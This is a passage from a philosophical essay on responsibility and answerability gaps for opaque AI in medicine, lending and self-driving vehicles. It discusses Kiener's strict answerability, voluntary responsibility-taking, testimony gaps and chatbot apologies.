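Giving an answer is a small burden, which weakens one of his main reasons for leaving gaps open. It would be unjust to make one developer pay for every false alarm from a tool that benefits thousands of people, but much less unjust to ask her to spend an afternoon explaining what she knows. So victims may be able to fairly ask more people for an answer than for money, provided that those people have something to tell them.

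### When nobody can supply the reasons

Chief executives often fill gaps on behalf of their companies, for example by apologising for an oil spill while the company pays for the damage. Da Silva doubts that they can always supply the company's reasons. A new chief executive may find it hard to explain what the company did before she arrived, though she could at least question the staff and read the minutes. Da Silva remarks that if her company makes an opaque version of the tool in False Positives, she may *never* be able to supply the reasons.

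Someone else might know the reasons. Da Silva does not discuss what follows if nobody does, but his conditions suggest that it would then be inappropriate to ask anyone to fill the gap. Suppose a patient asks why the tool mistook her healthy lung for a cancerous one, and no doctor, programmer or outside expert can find out. Nobody can address this particular harm, so the third condition fails. This inference matches his treatment of apologies. He says that if nobody is left to accept an apology, apologising cannot close that gap and nobody has to try.

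The inference applies only to the missing answer. The hospital can still pay for the patient's needless treatment and apologize, and the programmers can still try to reduce the number of false alarms. She may also have questions that someone at the hospital can answer, such as why it bought a tool with so many false alarms.

Even so, this result is uncomfortable because it seems to reward opacity. The less anyone can discover about a system, the fewer people its victims are entitled to ask to explain it. A bank that wanted to avoid questions might therefore prefer a model nobody could understand. Da Silva can reply that wanting to avoid questions doesn't justify letting a gap arise, so the bank should have chosen a different model. That is true, but it doesn't help an applicant the bank has already rejected.

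Organisations should therefore have to show that they have looked properly for an explanation before they claim that there is none. In the Apple Card dispute, the bank had much more to say once a regulator asked. Some explanations are also harder to find than others. If engineers could find the cause of the patient's false alarm in a month, somebody can address the harm, and the question is whether an answer is worth that much work.

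### Whether a compensation fund could replace an answer

Da Silva regards filling a gap as a second-best solution at most. If victims only need money, an insurance scheme can pay them without holding anyone responsible, and he finds calls for a no-fault scheme for medical AI plausible. Such a scheme would leave the gap in blame, but no single developer would bear the cost of a tool that benefits everybody.

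A no-fault scheme, however, does not need to establish why a tool made a mistake, so a patient could be paid without ever finding out. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson similarly got a higher credit limit without an explanation. The fund could require hospitals to explain each error before it pays, but the explanation would then come from the hospital.

A more serious alternative to asking someone to fill the gap is to have an independent investigator examine the tool, as happens after an air crash, and report the findings to every patient. If an answer matters only for the information in it, this report would be enough, and Da Silva's sixth condition would then rule out calling on anyone else. But the report will not satisfy patients if they also want an answer from someone who owes them one.

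The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, on whose work Da Silva draws, holds that victims have "answerability interests". By this he means that they want someone to be obliged to explain, apologise and follow up, and they want to be able to insist on this or waive it. Such an obligation marks the harm as something that happened between people, unlike damage from a hailstorm. If Kiener is right, neither a fund nor an investigator can fully replace an answer from someone involved. A patient who mainly wants to know whether the tool will make the same mistake again might still get a better answer from the investigator.

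### Making oneself answerable by saying so

Kiener argued in 2022 that some people can create this obligation themselves. If an AI system has harmed someone and nobody is answerable for it, a person who was involved in building or using the system can still make himself answerable by declaring that he is. Kiener compares this to promising. Someone who promises to help a friend move house owes her help that he did not owe before. The friend gains some control, since she can hold him to the promise or release him. Kiener thinks that victims gain similar control when someone takes responsibility for what happened to them.

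Kiener uses "answerability" to mean an obligation to explain, so anyone who makes the declaration takes on a duty to give reasons. Other obligations may follow, such as apologising, checking on the victim and trying to prevent a repetition.

Kiener does not think that people can make themselves *blameworthy* in this way. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a senior military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command. Kiener objects that her acceptance never makes a difference. If she is at fault, others may blame her whether or not she agreed to it, and if she is not at fault, nothing she says can make blame appropriate. A person can, however, owe an explanation without having done anything wrong.

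Only people with some involvement in a harm can take responsibility for it, because victims would find a declaration from a complete stranger pointless or even insulting. The declaration means more from someone who was close to the harm or contributed significantly to it. Taking responsibility is usually generous, but Kiener believes it can be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could do it meaningfully. Employers could also make taking responsibility a condition of certain jobs, which would amount to strict answerability.

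Kiener builds on an older debate about accidents. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver merely observed that it was not his fault, he would be right, but something would be missing. Williams drew conclusions from such cases about the role of luck in morality. Enoch (2011), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, concludes instead that people in the driver's position are not responsible for what happened but may have a moral duty to *take* responsibility for it, and that they become responsible by doing so.

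Enoch thinks people can become responsible for something by taking responsibility for it only if it lies in the "penumbra" of their agency, between their own actions and what has nothing to do with them. They are already responsible for their own actions, and nobody alive today can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves by taking responsibility for it. The penumbra may include the actions of one's young children or one's country, and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own actions. A doctor's reliance on an opaque tool seems to fit well here, because she chose to use it but could not control its result. Kiener replaces the rather vague idea of a penumbra with a requirement that the person helped to develop or use the system.

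Many people will still find this implausible, because responsibility for past harm seems to depend on what someone did and knew at the time, and no announcement can change that. Enoch and Kiener both accept part of this objection, as their views on Jefferson and on blame show. They can reply that the announcement leaves the doctor's past unchanged and only means that she now owes the patient an explanation. People take on new obligations every day by speaking.

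This reply is convincing about obligations, but it makes the claim more modest. The mother who hid her son was answerable for doing so because she had reasons for it. A doctor who declares herself answerable for a tool's error had no reasons of her own for the error. She is more like a press officer who has agreed to take questions about a colleague's decision and can only pass on what the colleague tells her. Kiener grants that he is departing from the usual view that people are answerable for what reflects their own judgement.

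In *Moral Entanglement*, Goetze (2021) objects that the declaration is often redundant. In one example, Alex's teenage daughter Betty injures several people in an armed robbery. Alex did not pressure her into it or bring her up badly, yet he feels that he should apologise to the victims and help with their bills. On Enoch's account, Alex has a duty to take on these obligations, and he has to fulfil them only once he has taken them on. Goetze suggests testing this by asking what we would complain about if Alex did nothing. If we would complain that he had failed to help, rather than that he had failed to take on an obligation, he owed the help all along. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze applies moral entanglement to the harm that autonomous systems cause.

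Kiener has a partial answer. A victim's interest in having someone answerable does not make anyone answerable, just as a man's wish that his neighbour were obliged to paint his house does not create that obligation. Even where obligations already exist, they may be vague, and a dozen engineers and managers may each expect one of the others to deal with them. A declaration tells the victim whom to ask, which is a benefit even if there is no gap. Kiener now rejects the premise that there is one, arguing in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility.

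Words alone may also not be enough. Boll (2024), in *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility*, argues that taking responsibility requires an appropriate attitude, an acknowledgement of one's role and its effect on everyone concerned, and steps to put things right. A bank that printed "we take full responsibility for this decision" on every refusal would do almost none of this.

Declaring oneself answerable does not make an opaque system any clearer. A doctor who makes herself answerable for a diagnosis knows no more about it than before. Kiener holds that people can make themselves answerable only if they can satisfy the victim's interests in at least some basic way. If the patient only wants to know why the tool made its mistake, and nobody can find out, then the doctor either cannot make herself answerable for that or takes on a duty she cannot fulfil.

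### Sharing responsibility for opaque medical AI

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) apply Kiener's idea to a hospital case in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI tool with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. Without the tool, he would have trusted his own judgement. But he has perhaps disagreed with it several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

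Lang and colleagues believe that such tools can create four gaps, because nobody can anticipate which patients the tool will get wrong, explain to a patient how it arrived at its result, fully account for the harm afterwards, or prevent the error from happening again. Doctors normally have a duty to do all four. But Lang and colleagues reason that people can only be obliged to do what they are able to do, and an opaque tool makes it doubtful that doctors can fulfil these duties.

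Lang and colleagues illustrate what correcting an error can mean with the case of a New York hospital that wrongly discharged a 12-year-old boy, who died of sepsis soon afterwards. The hospital responded in 2012 with a new discharge policy and extra checklists. Lang and colleagues see these changes as something the hospital owed the boy and his family, as well as a protection for future patients. When an opaque tool misses a tumour, the hospital may not know which checks to add.

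Lang and colleagues propose that the people involved fill the gaps by voluntarily dividing responsibility among themselves. Clinicians and hospitals would take responsibility for explaining results and for harm already done. Programmers and their companies would take responsibility for anticipating and correcting errors, much as they already do when they fix bugs. No individual would have to take responsibility for everything, so the proposal avoids the unfairness of Da Silva's scapegoat cases. Lang and colleagues recommend it only for medicine and leave open whether it would work elsewhere.

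Lang and colleagues use the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation" to explain why people who are not to blame should have to do this. A supererogatory act goes beyond the call of duty, and people can usually decline to do it without doing anything wrong. Occasionally, though, someone must either do the heroic thing or do something wrong for which nobody can blame him. Lang and colleagues think that opaque medical AI puts the people who choose to use it in this position. These people knew that the tool would sometimes make errors nobody could explain. Using it may well have been the right choice, since rejecting it would have left patients exposed to human bias and error, but they must still take responsibility for the consequences.

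If that is the reason, it is unclear why refusing should be blameless. A hospital that knowingly bought an opaque tool, used it on a patient who then died, and declined to speak to the family would surely deserve some criticism. Fear of lawsuits might lead the hospital to offer only sympathy. Lang and colleagues reply that offering only sympathy would ignore the gap, and that doctors should face fewer claims overall if the tool makes fewer mistakes than they do.

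Lang and colleagues also suggest what the radiologist might say to a patient who has suffered such an error. He would explain that he relied on "technology which rarely makes mistakes", that he did not recommend a biopsy, and that this did grave harm. He would apologize and say he had believed he was sparing the patient invasive surgery. This is a decent apology, and it gives some of his reasons. But they define the explanatory gap as having no one to explain how or why the tool reached its result, and he does not explain that. By their own principle, he cannot have a duty to explain it if doing so is impossible, and volunteering does not change whether he can.

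The apology also doesn't mention that the radiologist suspected cancer but deferred to the tool because it had a better record than he did. He could easily explain this, and the patient would probably want to know it more than anything in the speech. Anyone may ask him about it, whether or not he has volunteered to fill a gap, because deferring to the tool was his own decision, made for his own reasons.

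## The case that many people are answerable and there is no gap

Kiener thinks the radiologist has to answer for the missed tumour as well as for deferring to the tool, and that many of the people who built and tested the tool also have to answer for the tumour, even if none of them did anything wrong. If that is right, opaque AI causes no shortage of answerable people, and there may be more of them than a victim could question.

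### The lorry driver who was not at fault

The argument starts from Williams's lorry driver. He could not have foreseen the child's death or prevented it, and many philosophers conclude that he is not morally responsible for it. Kiener, in *Strict Moral Answerability*, argues that he is. The case gives rise to what Kiener calls the Lorry Driver Paradox, a set of three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true. They can be put roughly like this:

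1. The driver owes the child's parents an answer for the death, which a passer-by who saw it does not.
2. People owe such an answer only for things they are morally responsible for.
3. Nobody is morally responsible for a harm that he could not foresee or prevent and that shows no fault in him.

Shoemaker would give up the first claim. He thinks people are answerable for what reflects their judgement, meaning they either still endorse their reasons or could sensibly look back and decide differently next time. The driver had no reason for hitting the child and has nothing to decide differently. Kiener keeps the first claim and gives up the third.

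Kiener proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Everyone who drives has an obligation to avoid hitting people, so the driver meets both conditions, even though he drove as carefully as anyone could. Kiener calls this answerability "strict" because it requires no fault, borrowing the word from the legal philosopher Antony Duff.

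Strict answerability is milder than strict liability in law. Under strict liability, a court can punish someone or make him pay however careful he was. A strictly answerable driver must show that he took care, but he can escape blame by doing so. Kiener adds that even if the parents already know, perhaps from an eyewitness, that the driver was careful, they are entitled to hear it from him.

### Why the driver may not walk away

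Kiener defends this with an idea from another legal philosopher, John Gardner, who held that a reason does not "evaporate" when someone fails to act on it. A father who has a reason to take his children to the beach today, but cannot, has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. He has this reason even if he was right to stay at home.

The reasoning about the beach does not extend easily to the lorry, because the father did not do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver took every precaution anyone could ask of him. Kiener replies that the driver fell short in another sense, because his precautions were meant to prevent collisions and he hit a child anyway. A critic could answer that if the driver's obligation was to take care, he fulfilled it, and there is no next best thing left for him to do. I would therefore not rest the case on the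 obligation alone.

The stronger version of the argument appeals to the reason drivers have a duty to take care, which is to avoid running people over. This driver did run someone over.

Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, similarly argues that when people owe compensation for something that was not their fault, the duty typically extends a responsibility they already had to prevent that sort of outcome. This duty is compelling because people count on each other for outcomes. A pedestrian counts on drivers not to hit her, and if one does, it is little comfort to her that the driver tried not to.

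Kiener works out the next best thing for the driver by asking what the driver must not do. If the driver told the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, most people would find him callous. His indifference would wrong the parents a second time, which philosophers call "expressive harm". He can avoid this by answering them. The parents suffered far more from the accident than the driver did, but their right to question him gives them an advantage over him in at least one respect.

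Kiener offers this argument as an inference to the best explanation and says it is not conclusive. He assumes that the driver may not walk away, and claims that strict answerability explains this better than anything else does. The argument is therefore weaker if another explanation works about as well. One alternative is that the parents may question the driver only because he knows best whether he was careless. Kiener would reply that they may question him even when they know he was not. Another is that the driver owes them only kindness. That is harder to rule out, though kindness does not explain why they could *demand* an answer. Someone who thinks they could not demand one has little reason to accept strict answerability.

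### Carol, Dan and the crash

Kiener then replaces the lorry with a self-driving vehicle. Carol is the lead engineer who developed its software, and Dan operates it. Both are as blameless as the lorry driver.

In one version of the case, an unexpected anomaly in Carol's software and the settings Dan chose both make the vehicle accelerate, and either would have caused the crash by itself. Kiener concludes that Carol and Dan are both fully answerable. He follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denies that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people share it. Dan therefore cannot excuse himself by pointing out that Carol caused the crash too.

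It would be different if Carol's software had been only a backup. Suppose Dan's settings made the vehicle speed up, and a fault in Carol's software would have done so if his settings had not. Only Dan is then answerable for the crash, because the fault in her software never took effect.

Kiener thinks that most harm from AI has several causes, none of which was enough on its own. In his example, Carol's software speeds the vehicle up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted the vehicle with tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the vehicle speeds up, skids and crashes. The crash would not have happened without both the software and the tyres.

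The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that people are responsible in proportion to their causal contribution, and only for the part of an outcome that they caused. Kiener agrees that responsibility is proportional to causal contribution, but denies that each person is responsible for only part of the outcome. Carol and Dan each partly caused the whole crash, so nobody can divide it into a part that Carol caused and a part that Dan caused.

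It is also hard to say how large a contribution is, because theories of causation give different answers. If causing something means transferring energy to it, Carol and Dan contributed less to the crash in the fog than to the earlier one, where either of them did enough to cause it alone. If causing something means making a difference to whether it happens, they contributed more in the fog, because either of them could have prevented that crash by acting differently.

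Kiener can leave this unsettled because answerability has no degrees. The victims either may ask Dan for his reasons or may not. But his duty to reply can be stronger or weaker, and the victims may have reason to approach those with the most responsibility first. An engineer who made one small adjustment to a sensor may have a weaker duty to reply than Carol, but having made only a small contribution does not excuse the engineer from answering.

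The obligation clause prevents the victims from questioning whoever taught Carol to program, who helped cause the harm but had no particular duty to guard against car crashes. But the clause excludes hardly anyone who worked on the vehicle, because Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using an AI system has a general obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with it. They also have duties that depend on their roles, such as testers' duty to try unusual scenarios and users' duty to stay alert.

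The duties that come with a role are easy to accept, but it is less obvious that the general obligation applies to a contractor who spent a week labelling photographs of road signs. Without that obligation, there would still be several people to ask, but perhaps not an abundance.

### Too many people to ask

The abundance of answerable people creates a dilemma, which Kiener regards as the real problem about responsibility and AI. Victims cannot in practice hold everyone answerable, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

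This could explain why the professionals interviewed for *No One to Blame* described accountability for AI as missing. If forty people are answerable and each leaves it to the others to reply, the victim hears nothing, just as she would if nobody were answerable. But all forty still owe her an answer, so there is no gap to fill, only a need for a fair way to choose who replies. Kiener now thinks that volunteering could provide one, because a person who declares himself answerable gives others permission to single him out.

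The worry about injustice is weaker for answers than for punishment or payment, because giving an answer is such a small burden. Kiener also allows victims to begin with the people who bear the most responsibility, so the starting point is not arbitrary.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) maps who is responsible in a scenario where seafarers die in a collision. It finds that responsibility spreads across many people and raises the question of whether more of it should fall on a few who had more control. Control may be a good basis for deciding whom to blame, but it is a less reliable guide to who can explain what happened, because the executives who approved a system may have had the most control over it and know the least about why it failed.

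Critics may object that strict answerability is not real responsibility, or that a gap in blame remains. Gardner answers the first objection by arguing that responsibility matters for much more than blame, and that without it people's own actions would be of no special concern to them. The accident does seem to concern the driver in a way that it does not concern the passer-by.

On the second point, Kiener replies that the lack of blame is a gap only if people need it. He suggests that once people can hold each other answerable in a fair and workable way, they will need blame only where the answers reveal a fault. The philosophers who wanted Herbert to make the final decision would disagree, partly because they think he will take more care if others may blame him. Kiener thinks having to answer encourages care too. That is plausible, but his reply depends on a fair and workable way to hold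 people answerable, and his own dilemma is that nobody has one yet.

The book *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Kiener, 2025) brings together the paradox, strict answerability and abundance, and also discusses why apologies matter. It defends a method that Kiener calls the "legal lead", which is to learn about moral responsibility by studying legal responsibility. One of his legal sources is the reverse burden of proof. Prosecutors normally have to prove their whole case, but on some points the law requires the defendant to prove his innocence, for instance by showing that he had a good reason to carry a knife in public. The lorry driver similarly has to show that he took care. Another source is state immunity, which generally protects a state from being tried in another country's courts unless it waives the protection. A person who volunteers to answer for an AI system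 does something similar to waiving immunity, because he lets others make a demand of him that they could not otherwise fairly have made of him alone.

### Tigard and Tollon on why no gap arises

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, reaches a similar conclusion without strict answerability. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* reconstructs the argument as two cases. If people can trace responsibility for a machine's action to a human, they can hold that person responsible, and there is no gap. If they cannot, and it would not be fitting to hold the machine responsible either, then demanding that someone be responsible is a mistake, and there is still no gap.

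The second half of this argument is too quick. The audience in a theatre with no fire exit can still complain that there ought to be one. The loan applicant can likewise complain that there ought to be somebody who can answer her. Tigard could reply that the audience can complain to whoever designed the theatre. That is a good reply, but it relies on the first half of the argument, so he would have to show in each case that there is such a person.

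Tigard also argues that responsibility is flexible and includes more than blame. *Find the Gap* agrees that people hold each other responsible all the time despite gaps in what they know and control, but objects that Tigard does not give a clear justification for these practices. It looks for one in the work of Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who think holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. If so, it may be worth asking the loan officer for his reasons even when his first answers are poor, because he will expect the question next time.

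People may still not get the answers they want. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (Tigard, 2021) gives the example of a refused bank loan, where even the system's designers may be unable to explain the decision.

Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, asks whether machines that seem to act for themselves undermine responsibility. He starts from P. F. Strawson's 1962 argument that responsibility rests on "reactive attitudes" such as resentment. People suspend these attitudes when someone has an excuse or is exempt. A passenger who spills coffee on his neighbour during turbulence has an excuse, because the spill shows no ill will. A small child is exempt, because she is not yet the kind of agent who can deserve resentment.

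Tollon argues that AI systems are exempt from responsibility, whether as attributability, answerability or accountability, and therefore leave our ordinary judgements of responsibility intact. He accepts that people may still be angry when a self-driving car hurts someone, and may be troubled to find no fitting target for their anger.

This is a useful corrective, since *No One to Blame* warns that people who see AI systems as human-like may shift responsibility onto them. But ruling out the AI system doesn't show who, if anyone, is responsible. In the same way, we can accept that a dog isn't responsible for biting a postman without knowing whether its owner has to answer for the bite.

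### An older dispute about being and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of this disagreement to Strawson. Before him, philosophers commonly assumed that a person is responsible because he has capacities such as control, and that others may hold him responsible because he is. Strawson argued the reverse, that our practices of holding each other responsible determine who is responsible.

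Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by which of these views their language suggests. Robert Sparrow and Heather Roff start from the idea of being responsible, and find a gap because nobody has enough control over an autonomous weapon. Himmelreich starts from the same idea but finds no gap, because a commander who cannot control the harm a weapon does can still control the *risk* of that harm. Tigard and Coeckelbergh start from the idea of holding someone responsible and find no gap. Oimann and Tollon found no author who starts from holding someone responsible and finds a gap.

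Seven authors are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. If our practices determine who is responsible, we can often adapt them until somebody is. But a bank could also train its customers to stop asking for reasons, and it would be odd to conclude that the bank no longer had to answer. Philosophers who follow Strawson can reply that a practice must also be fitting, meaning that there are good reasons for it. They then have to say what those reasons are, much as their opponents have to say which capacities matter.

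Kiener's view partly fits both sides. For him, the driver is answerable because of what the driver did and was obliged to prevent, whatever anyone feels about it. But much of Kiener's evidence is how people would react if the driver walked away, and he thinks people can take and negotiate some forms of responsibility as well as discover them.

### Whether strict answerability covers a refused loan

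In the loan case, where the outcome is a refusal rather than a crash, the causation clause is easy to satisfy. The firm that built the model supplied the applicant's score, the bank's managers set the cutoff, and the officer applied the cutoff to the score, so all of them helped to cause the refusal.

The obligation clause is harder to satisfy, because it covers only harm that these people had an obligation to guard against. Kiener gives discrimination by a hiring algorithm as an example, and discrimination in lending is surely another. If the applicant's score was high because of the street she lives in, and the street was a proxy for her race, then the officer, the managers and the engineers are all strictly answerable to her. If the model made a mistake and she would have repaid the loan, the clause may still apply, though it is less clear that a bank has an obligation to her to predict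 accurately. If her debts really are twice her income, the refusal was correct and may even have protected her, and a bank has no obligation to guard against correct refusals.

The applicant therefore cannot tell whether the clause applies to her until she knows why her score was high, which is what she wanted to ask. An opaque model can hide whether any relevant harm has occurred, whereas in the lorry case everyone can see that a child is dead before anyone questions the driver.

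Kiener can respond with his observation that people often demand answers to find out whether others met their obligations. A reverse burden of proof would suit this purpose, since the bank would have to show that it had not discriminated against her. But this goes beyond his condition, which requires an actual harm, not just a possible one.

He can also point out that his condition is sufficient but not necessary, so people who do not meet it may be answerable on other grounds. The officer had a reason for refusing the applicant, and the managers had reasons for where they set the cutoff. On Smith's more familiar view, that is enough to make them answerable for those decisions, even if the refusal was correct. Strict answerability matters more for the engineers, who made no decision about this applicant.

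So the applicant probably has several people to ask, but each can give reasons only for their own part. The managers can defend the cutoff, an engineer can say why she trained the model on those records, and the officer can say why he followed the score, but none of them could tell the applicant why her score was high.

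## The case for building systems and institutions that can answer

Before the next applicant arrives, the bank could change that by choosing a model its staff understand better, writing down what the model is supposed to consider, or giving the officer the time and authority to look into a refusal. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore treat answerability as something organisations can build and strengthen, not only as a fact to establish after someone has been harmed.

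### What is missing when nobody meets the patient

Most arguments for a responsibility gap begin with the observation that nobody fully understood or controlled what an AI system did. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, in *Find the Gap*, call this a red herring, because people often do not understand or control what they themselves do. Hunger, tiredness and unnoticed stereotypes influence their decisions, and afterwards they may sincerely give reasons that played no part in them. Some of the evidence for this is weak. Vallor and Vierkant mention an experiment in which glimpses of a national flag, too brief to notice, moved people's votes towards the political centre, and they acknowledge that researchers dispute whether such results replicate. But the argument hardly depends on such results, since most people can remember doing something they could not explain.

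People hold each other responsible anyway. Vallor and Vierkant defend this by comparing responsibility to a skill such as mountain biking. People have to keep practising it, partly by noticing how others react to them. A driver who sees how badly he frightened a pedestrian may slow down at the next crossing, even if he never works out why he didn't see her.

Explaining yourself is only one part of this skill. If a friend lends you her car and a stranger scrapes it while it is parked, you are not at fault, but you still owe her an account of what happened and perhaps some help with the police report.

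On this view, AI threatens the mutual vulnerability that makes people respond to one another. Suppose a doctor misses a diagnosis and her patient is left permanently disabled. Even in hindsight, she cannot say why she missed it. Both of them still know that she must answer for it, and his distress may lead her to check the next difficult case with a colleague.

Now suppose the patient uploads his test results and an AI system makes the same mistake. The system's team includes engineers, data scientists and a medical professional who occasionally checks samples of its diagnoses. None of them has met the patient, and it is unclear which of them, if any, owes him an answer. But if a single doctor had invented, built and deployed the system, the patient could obviously turn to her, even if she understood its mistake no better than the team did.

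The example of the lone inventor is the most persuasive part of the argument because it changes only the number of people and leaves the system just as opaque. It suggests that patients have nobody to turn to mainly because so many people share the work. It does not show that opacity is harmless, since the inventor can apologise and promise to retest the system but cannot tell the patient why it was wrong. Kiener would add that everyone on the larger team is already answerable. Even if he is right, team members who will never face the patient have little to prompt them to reply.

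Meeting the people affected is not enough either. An airline's desk agent meets stranded passengers all day, but he did not cancel their flight, knows only what his screen shows and may have no power to rebook them. The passengers know it would be unfair to be angry with him. The loan officer is like the doctor if he can overrule the score, but like the desk agent if he must refuse everyone above the cutoff.

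Vallor and Vierkant point out that corporations and bureaucracies had this problem long before AI. They think automation makes it worse by splitting what used to be one person's decision into fragments, and they admit that they have identified the problem without solving it. *The Vulnerability Gap*, from the Centre for Technomoral Futures, describes a doctoral project they supervise, which should run until 2028.

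### What people want to be told

The two philosophers also took part in a project at their university that tried to find out what kinds of answers people need. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Making systems answer*, the project combined philosophy, law, cognitive science and computer science, and led to a practical handbook for organisations.

Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues describe the early results in *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*. The team held 12 exploratory conversations and 13 interviews with people working in health, finance and government, including clinicians, data scientists and chief executives. It then ran four focus groups of eight people, one for each field and one for the public.

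People wanted to know how a system worked in practice, why it did what it did, and who else relied on it. A patient might ask whether her doctor uses the system often, or whether other patients like her depend on it. When little was at stake, people would accept answers from the system itself, as long as they were accurate, short and open to follow-up questions. The organisations recognised that they had to provide answers, but they were guessing which answers to give, based on their experience before they had such systems.

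*Exploring expert and public perceptions of answerability* (Hatherall and Sethi, 2025) reports that focus groups often needed answers about the future, and about how an organisation's values were built into its system. Members of the public and professionals also had different ideas of what counts as harm. A bank that prepares answers only about what its own staff regard as harmful may therefore be unable to answer some of its customers.

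Thirty-two people in focus groups cannot show how common these wishes are, and people who want an answer may not be better off with one. Still, the loan officer could meet several of these wishes without understanding the model. He could tell the applicant how often the model is wrong, how often his colleagues overrule it and what will happen if she applies again.

Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues (2023) also built a prototype chatbot to help people get answers from organisations. In *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems*, they demonstrate it on the real case of Kathryn, a woman with endometriosis whose hospital suddenly stopped giving her opioids. A program had given her a high risk score for addiction because her pets' opioid prescriptions were listed under her name. The hospital had bought the program from another company, which got its data from pharmacies, the state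 and other healthcare providers, so it was hard to tell who should answer her.

The chatbot takes the user through up to three stages. It first gives reasons for the decision, which she can challenge. If she shows that a reason rests on false information, the organisation can change the decision. If she has suffered harm, it can offer a remedy, such as money or a promise to change the system. The chatbot contacts staff when it has no answer, and the user can ask for a human at any stage. In the demonstration, Kathryn reports the error, the hospital verifies it and restarts her treatment, and she accepts its offer of a remedy.

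The designers wrote this happy ending, and they had not yet tried the chatbot on real patients. The chatbot also suits Kathryn's case unusually well, because somebody could find the false record and correct it. If the loan applicant asked such a chatbot why her score was high, it would pass her question to the bank's staff, who do not know. She must therefore be able to reach a human being, or the chatbot would be another barrier between her and anyone who could help.

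### Devices that reply for themselves

Tigard wants some devices to have "technological answerability", the capacity to recognise a person's demand for an answer and respond to it directly. His proposal builds on the philosopher John Danaher's worry that automation severs the connection between what people do and what happens to them. Tigard thinks devices make this worse when they behave in ways their users cannot understand.

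Tigard distinguishes answers from technical explanations. If a listener asks a music app why it recommended a new band, the app might reply that the record label had paid to reach listeners like her. If an elderly woman asks her robotic assistant why the lights have dimmed, it might reply that she sleeps better when they dim at seven. Neither person needs to know how the neural network works.

His idea concerns devices that people use regularly, and he does not think that these devices are moral agents or have reasons as people do. He argues only that people who value direct exchanges may have reason to want some devices that answer, not that engineers should build them. He accepts that some users would find the answers superficial, and that a device good at answering might also be good at deceiving.

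If a model with this capacity accurately showed the loan applicant that her score was high because her debts were twice her income, she would know more than the officer could tell her. But Vallor and Vierkant object that Tigard treats answering mainly as an exchange of information. The model has nothing to lose if she is angry, and it cannot decide that the bank has been unfair to people with debts like hers.

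### Who stands behind what a machine says

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's statement justifies nothing unless a person stands behind it. They build on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats making a claim as a kind of action. A woman who says that a wire is pure copper commits herself to defending that claim if challenged, and to what follows from it, such as that the wire conducts electricity and is not aluminium.

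These commitments extend to what people do. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grab his favourite toy and run, which shows that he doesn't understand what he has said.

Sparrow and Flenady then argue that others can hold people responsible for their claims, as for their other actions, and that only someone who can bear that responsibility can make a claim at all. They add that nearly everyone in the debate agrees that machines cannot be morally responsible, and conclude that machines cannot make claims or give testimony. A machine's output is therefore worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it.

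The last step sounds too strong, given Brandom's example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot claims nothing, but anyone who knows how reliable it is can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady accept this and compare AI outputs to the squawks. They argue that the person who draws the inference is responsible for it and cannot pass that responsibility on to the parrot.

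This explains what is wrong with the officer's reply that the score was too high. If he treats the score as though the model had testified against the applicant, he is only excusing himself. To justify relying on the score, he would have to explain why he, or someone he has good reason to trust, considers the model reliable.

Sparrow and Flenady allow a person to vouch for a machine without fully understanding how it works. It may be enough that the person has a record of sound judgement and has watched the machine perform well over time. They add that the people who may rely on a machine must also be able to assess its use. If a police force uses a program to justify arrests in a neighbourhood it has long over-policed, an expert's assurance that the program works reliably does not settle whether the police should use it.

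One danger of vouching is that an organisation may hold an employee responsible for outputs that he never agreed to vouch for and cannot check, much like the unlucky developer in Da Silva's lottery. Sparrow and Flenady also think people can only "plaster over" the testimony gap rather than fill it, because a community can always discover that it was wrong to trust a machine.

### Chatbots that apologise and promise

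In 2021, Tigard described his talking music app as fictitious but conceivable. Chatbots can now respond to almost any demand for an answer in the language people use to apologise and make promises. This raises the question of whether such a system could take responsibility for what it says.

Sparrow and Flenady consider this in a footnote. They write that ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are coloured and cannot be green, but it cannot stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to stop. The point about stopping is weaker now that driverless cars stop at red lights and AI agents answer letters and arrange meetings, because machines can increasingly act in line with what they say. These developments don't affect the point about responsibility, because being able to talk about a red light doesn't make a system easier to hold responsible for driving through one.

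Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that fluent chatbots create a new kind of responsibility gap. Löhr imagines a household assistant that tells its user the wrong time for a film, apologises, and promises to be more careful. Among people, such statements create obligations to particular listeners. Someone who tells a friend when a shop closes, for instance, owes it to that friend to have got it right. When the assistant breaks its promise, the user wants to hold it to that promise, but the assistant does not seem capable of bearing responsibility.

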